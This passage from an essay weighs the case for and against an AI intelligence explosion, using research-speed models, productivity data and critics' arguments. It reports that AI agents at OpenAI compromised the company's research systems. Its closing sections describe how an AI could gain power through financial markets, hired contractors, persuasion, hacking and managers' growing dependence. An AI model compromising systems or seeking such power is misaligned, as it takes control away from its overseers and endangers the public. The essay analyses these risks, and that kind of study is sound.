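A related idea, the "speed explosion", goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research and that machines do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole series takes

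2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite. Physics rules that out, but the calculation also has a more ordinary flaw, because it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research.

Ideas usually get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish to catch go first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

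So machines would get better at research while the research got harder, and what matters is which happens faster. Suppose each doubling of ability takes w times as much research as the one before, and that machines with twice the ability do research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

w / 2

times as long as the one before. Growth speeds up if w is less than 2 and slows down if it is more. Here are two invented cases in which the first doubling takes a year:

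| Doubling | Months, if w = 1.5 | Months, if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 6.8 | 27 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 60.8 |
| All five | About 3 years | About 13 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the machines improve fast enough to compensate, and growth would become infinite within four years if nothing else stopped it. In the second, growth keeps slowing but never ends.

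Walsh argues that diminishing returns could prevent runaway growth. If each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve for ever without more than doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking improvements can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. He is right, but the series is poor support for an explosion because it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. His stronger reply is that a system that improves may also get better at finding improvements.

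### What chips and software suggest

The best-known measurement of how fast ideas get harder to find is by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but in 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Thorstad cites this as a reason to expect progress in AI to slow.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise is only about 15% per doubling, which makes w about 1.15. If a computer with twice as many transistors could do twice as much research, each doubling would take less than 60% as long as the one before. In practice the doublings did not speed up, because people did the research and their number grew only about fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

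But a computer with twice as many transistors is probably not twice as good at research. Thorstad cites a review of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. How serious this is depends on the scale used to measure performance. For chess and Go, the review used Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds.

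Forethought, a British research group, has tried to estimate whether automated AI research would accelerate. Its paper *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses r, the number of times ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which is equivalent to the earlier condition that w is below 2, because w = 2^(1/r). For chips, Bloom's figures imply an r of about 5.

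For software, the estimates are much closer to 1. Past improvements in efficiency give 0.8 for chess programs and 1.4 for image recognition. After several adjustments, including one for the limited supply of computers for experiments, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. At 0.4 it takes almost three times as long, and at 3.6 it takes 61% as long. The range therefore includes both a marked slowdown and something close to Good's explosion.

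Davidson and colleagues judge that there is about a 50% chance that improvements in software alone would cause accelerating progress. They give about 65% for improvements in chip design alone, and about 90% if robots also build the chip factories and all these improvements reinforce one another. In making these judgements, they assume that AI has taken over the research completely, and they leave out regulation and any other human decision to slow progress.

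Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) reports in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that Davidson and Houlden's model also gives a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one. The model assumes that returns fall as software approaches its limits, so the burst of progress would eventually end. But even a short burst could take machines from slightly ahead of humans to far ahead.

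World population shows how such growth can begin and end. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could have more ideas about farming, and better farming could feed more people. Thorstad points out that in 1960 researchers extrapolated this trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed because families began to have fewer children, and there are now a little over eight billion people. But anyone in 1900 who had expected slow growth over the next century would also have been badly wrong.

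### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

By 2026 AI was doing a large share of the work at the leading companies, though people still directed it. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop where some experts saw this as the first stage of full automation and others saw it as one more software tool.

The figures on code are the most dramatic. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to Fortune (2026), and the company's engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. But research also involves choosing what to try and waiting for results. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast, the whole job goes only

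1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 8) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

Researchers' estimates of their own gains are similar. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and about twofold in its own research. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and METR warns against relying on either figure.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human researcher. As recently as May, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. The number of experiments per researcher was also at a record high, although OpenAI had more computers to run them on. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.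 OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR tested what AI could do without this help. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. The record was already down to about 86 seconds, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. The best models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were better value than people only up to a budget of at most about $3,000. They soon ran out of ideas, and people made more progress with larger budgets. The apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR checked them.

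METR published that test in July, and models have improved since, so it may already understate what AI can do alone. It also measures only one small part of AI research. Still, the method gives a clear sign to watch for. If AI becomes better value than people at every budget, across all the important kinds of AI research, people will no longer be needed to keep the process going.

Overall AI progress may already have accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Human researchers developed that method, so the acceleration is not by itself evidence that machines are improving machines.

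### Is intelligence enough for self-improvement?

Walsh calls his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest against an intelligence explosion. He thinks people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped anyone improve neural networks. People also find it far easier to learn the piano than to get better at learning in general.

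Yampolskiy concedes that this is probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, but replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. That is true, but it assumes that somebody has already built one. The objection has become weaker since 2016, because language models can now write and test training programs, which a speech recogniser could not. The gains METR measured on NanoGPT were modest, but they came from language models improving the way people train language models.

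Walsh argues from computational complexity that some problems get harder much faster than machines get better. In chess, for example, even an enormous gain in speed lets a machine look only a few moves further ahead. Some problems have no general solution, however fast the computer. Yampolskiy answers that a machine could be superintelligent without solving these, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. The limits also apply to people, so they can't put people ahead.

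In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. Most of what people can do, he wrote, comes from the books, tools and institutions around them, so an exceptional brain with no education would achieve little. In his view, designing an AI takes a civilisation, and a machine slightly cleverer than one engineer could not take over the work. He added that science has long improved its own tools without setting off runaway progress.

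Chollet is right that one engineer is the wrong comparison. But machines don't have to rebuild civilisation from nothing, because they can learn from its books and use its software. A company that can run a hundred thousand copies of a good AI researcher has something closer to a scientific community than to a single brain, although the copies may all have the same blind spots. Science has relied on human researchers, whose number grows slowly and whose brains hardly change. An intelligence explosion would require rapid growth in both the number of researchers and their intelligence.

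### Could people decide to stop it?

If Chalmers is right about the most likely obstacle, people's decisions matter more than the exact value of r. Some people want to slow down. IFP, an American policy institute, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop ways to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

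OpenAI's experience that summer shows why this is difficult. After discovering in July that AI agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down part of them and paused some training for two weeks. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in this part of its research fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction moved most of the research to other models without reducing the total very much. OpenAI says that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

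Chalmers noticed the same problem between countries. When he discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, for fear that another country would build it first. Developers who agreed to stop would also need a way to check on one another.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even very fast progress in AI research would change the world quickly. They argue that new methods still have to be turned into products, and that people and firms then take time to change how they work. Their main example is electric power, which had not clearly raised productivity nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, retrain their workers and reorganise production.

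Surveys of early AI use fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads. A tool from the American company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

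This is a good reason to expect hospitals, courts and schools to change slowly. It is less convincing about AI companies, which don't have to wait for customers before using their own products. Within about three months, OpenAI's agents went from doing less work than its researchers to doing three times as much. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while most of the economy worked much as before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that research methods might improve very fast, but expect the benefits and risks to come mainly from using AI in the world. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies have strong reasons to adopt a useful weapon quickly.

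### From intelligence to power

Even a large advantage in thinking does not automatically give anyone power. Mukunda's example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Many of the world's best physicists worked at its laboratory in Los Alamos, but the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the laboratory accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of nearly $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had required scientists but that they could not have built it alone.

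Mukunda also argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is quick and clear. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The brothers had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mathematics and programming give feedback in seconds. A cancer treatment may take years to show whether it works, so a cleverer researcher can choose better experiments but still has to wait for the results. Since AI succeeds first where feedback is fastest, Mukunda expects intelligence to help less and less with the problems that remain.

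He applies this to Amodei's prediction that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amodei has also asked which other inputs would run short once intelligence was plentiful. Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models much the same question economically. In any field, the gain depends on the share of the research that AI can do, how well it does it, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. The gain therefore varies between fields, and software could advance much faster while medicine improved only a little faster than before.

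Mukunda's case is strong against the idea that a superintelligence could cure every disease or build an army overnight, but it is weaker as a reason to feel safe. Los Alamos was a small part of the Manhattan Project's cost, but its scientists designed a weapon that nobody else could. A small group with a plan, money and authority directed the labour of more than a hundred thousand people, and most of the workers at the plants did not know what they were helping to make.

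A machine would need money and authority, but it would not need a body, because it could pay contractors online to do physical work. It might earn the money in financial markets, which Mukunda lists among the fields with fast feedback. It could also try to persuade people, though experiments have yet to compare AI with the best human persuaders when the stakes are high. The easiest way to gain authority would be for people to hand it over willingly. A firm that gets better results by following an AI's advice has good reason to follow it more often, and after a few years its managers may no longer be able to run the business without the AI.

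Some of the fields with fast feedback are also dangerous. An attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails within seconds, so AI can practise hacking much as it practises programming. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Mukunda is right that an advantage in thinking is not a power grid, but power grids rely on a great deal of software that could be hacked.

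Hutter distinguishes an "inward" explosion, in which machines make better use of a fixed amount of material, from an "outward" one, in which they turn more and more material into computers. People might watch an inward explosion from a safe distance without understanding it. In an outward one, people would have to compete with the machines for energy, land and metals, and he expects people to lose. Data centres have so far grown in both ways, with more chips and better ones, but people still decide where to build them.

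### A slow lead can still last

Most of the obstacles to an intelligence explosion would slow people down too. A clinical trial takes just as long for a human team, a shortage of electricity affects everyone's computers, and ideas are no easier for people to find. Once machines are ahead, slower progress makes the gap widen more slowly, but the gap closes only if people improve faster than the machines do.

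Suppose machines stop improving permanently at 121, as in the series that began with a gain of 10%, while people stand at 100. If people gained 0.3 points a year, the old pace of the Flynn effect, they would need 70 years to catch up, or longer if the machines improved at all during that time. These are not IQ points, though, and IQ scores have stopped rising in several rich countries.

People would still gain something from slower growth. With the table's invented numbers, five doublings take about thirteen years if ideas quickly get harder to find, and three if they don't. The extra ten years could give governments time to agree on rules and engineers time to learn how to check the machines' work. But a child selected as an embryo when the doublings began would still be at school when they ended.
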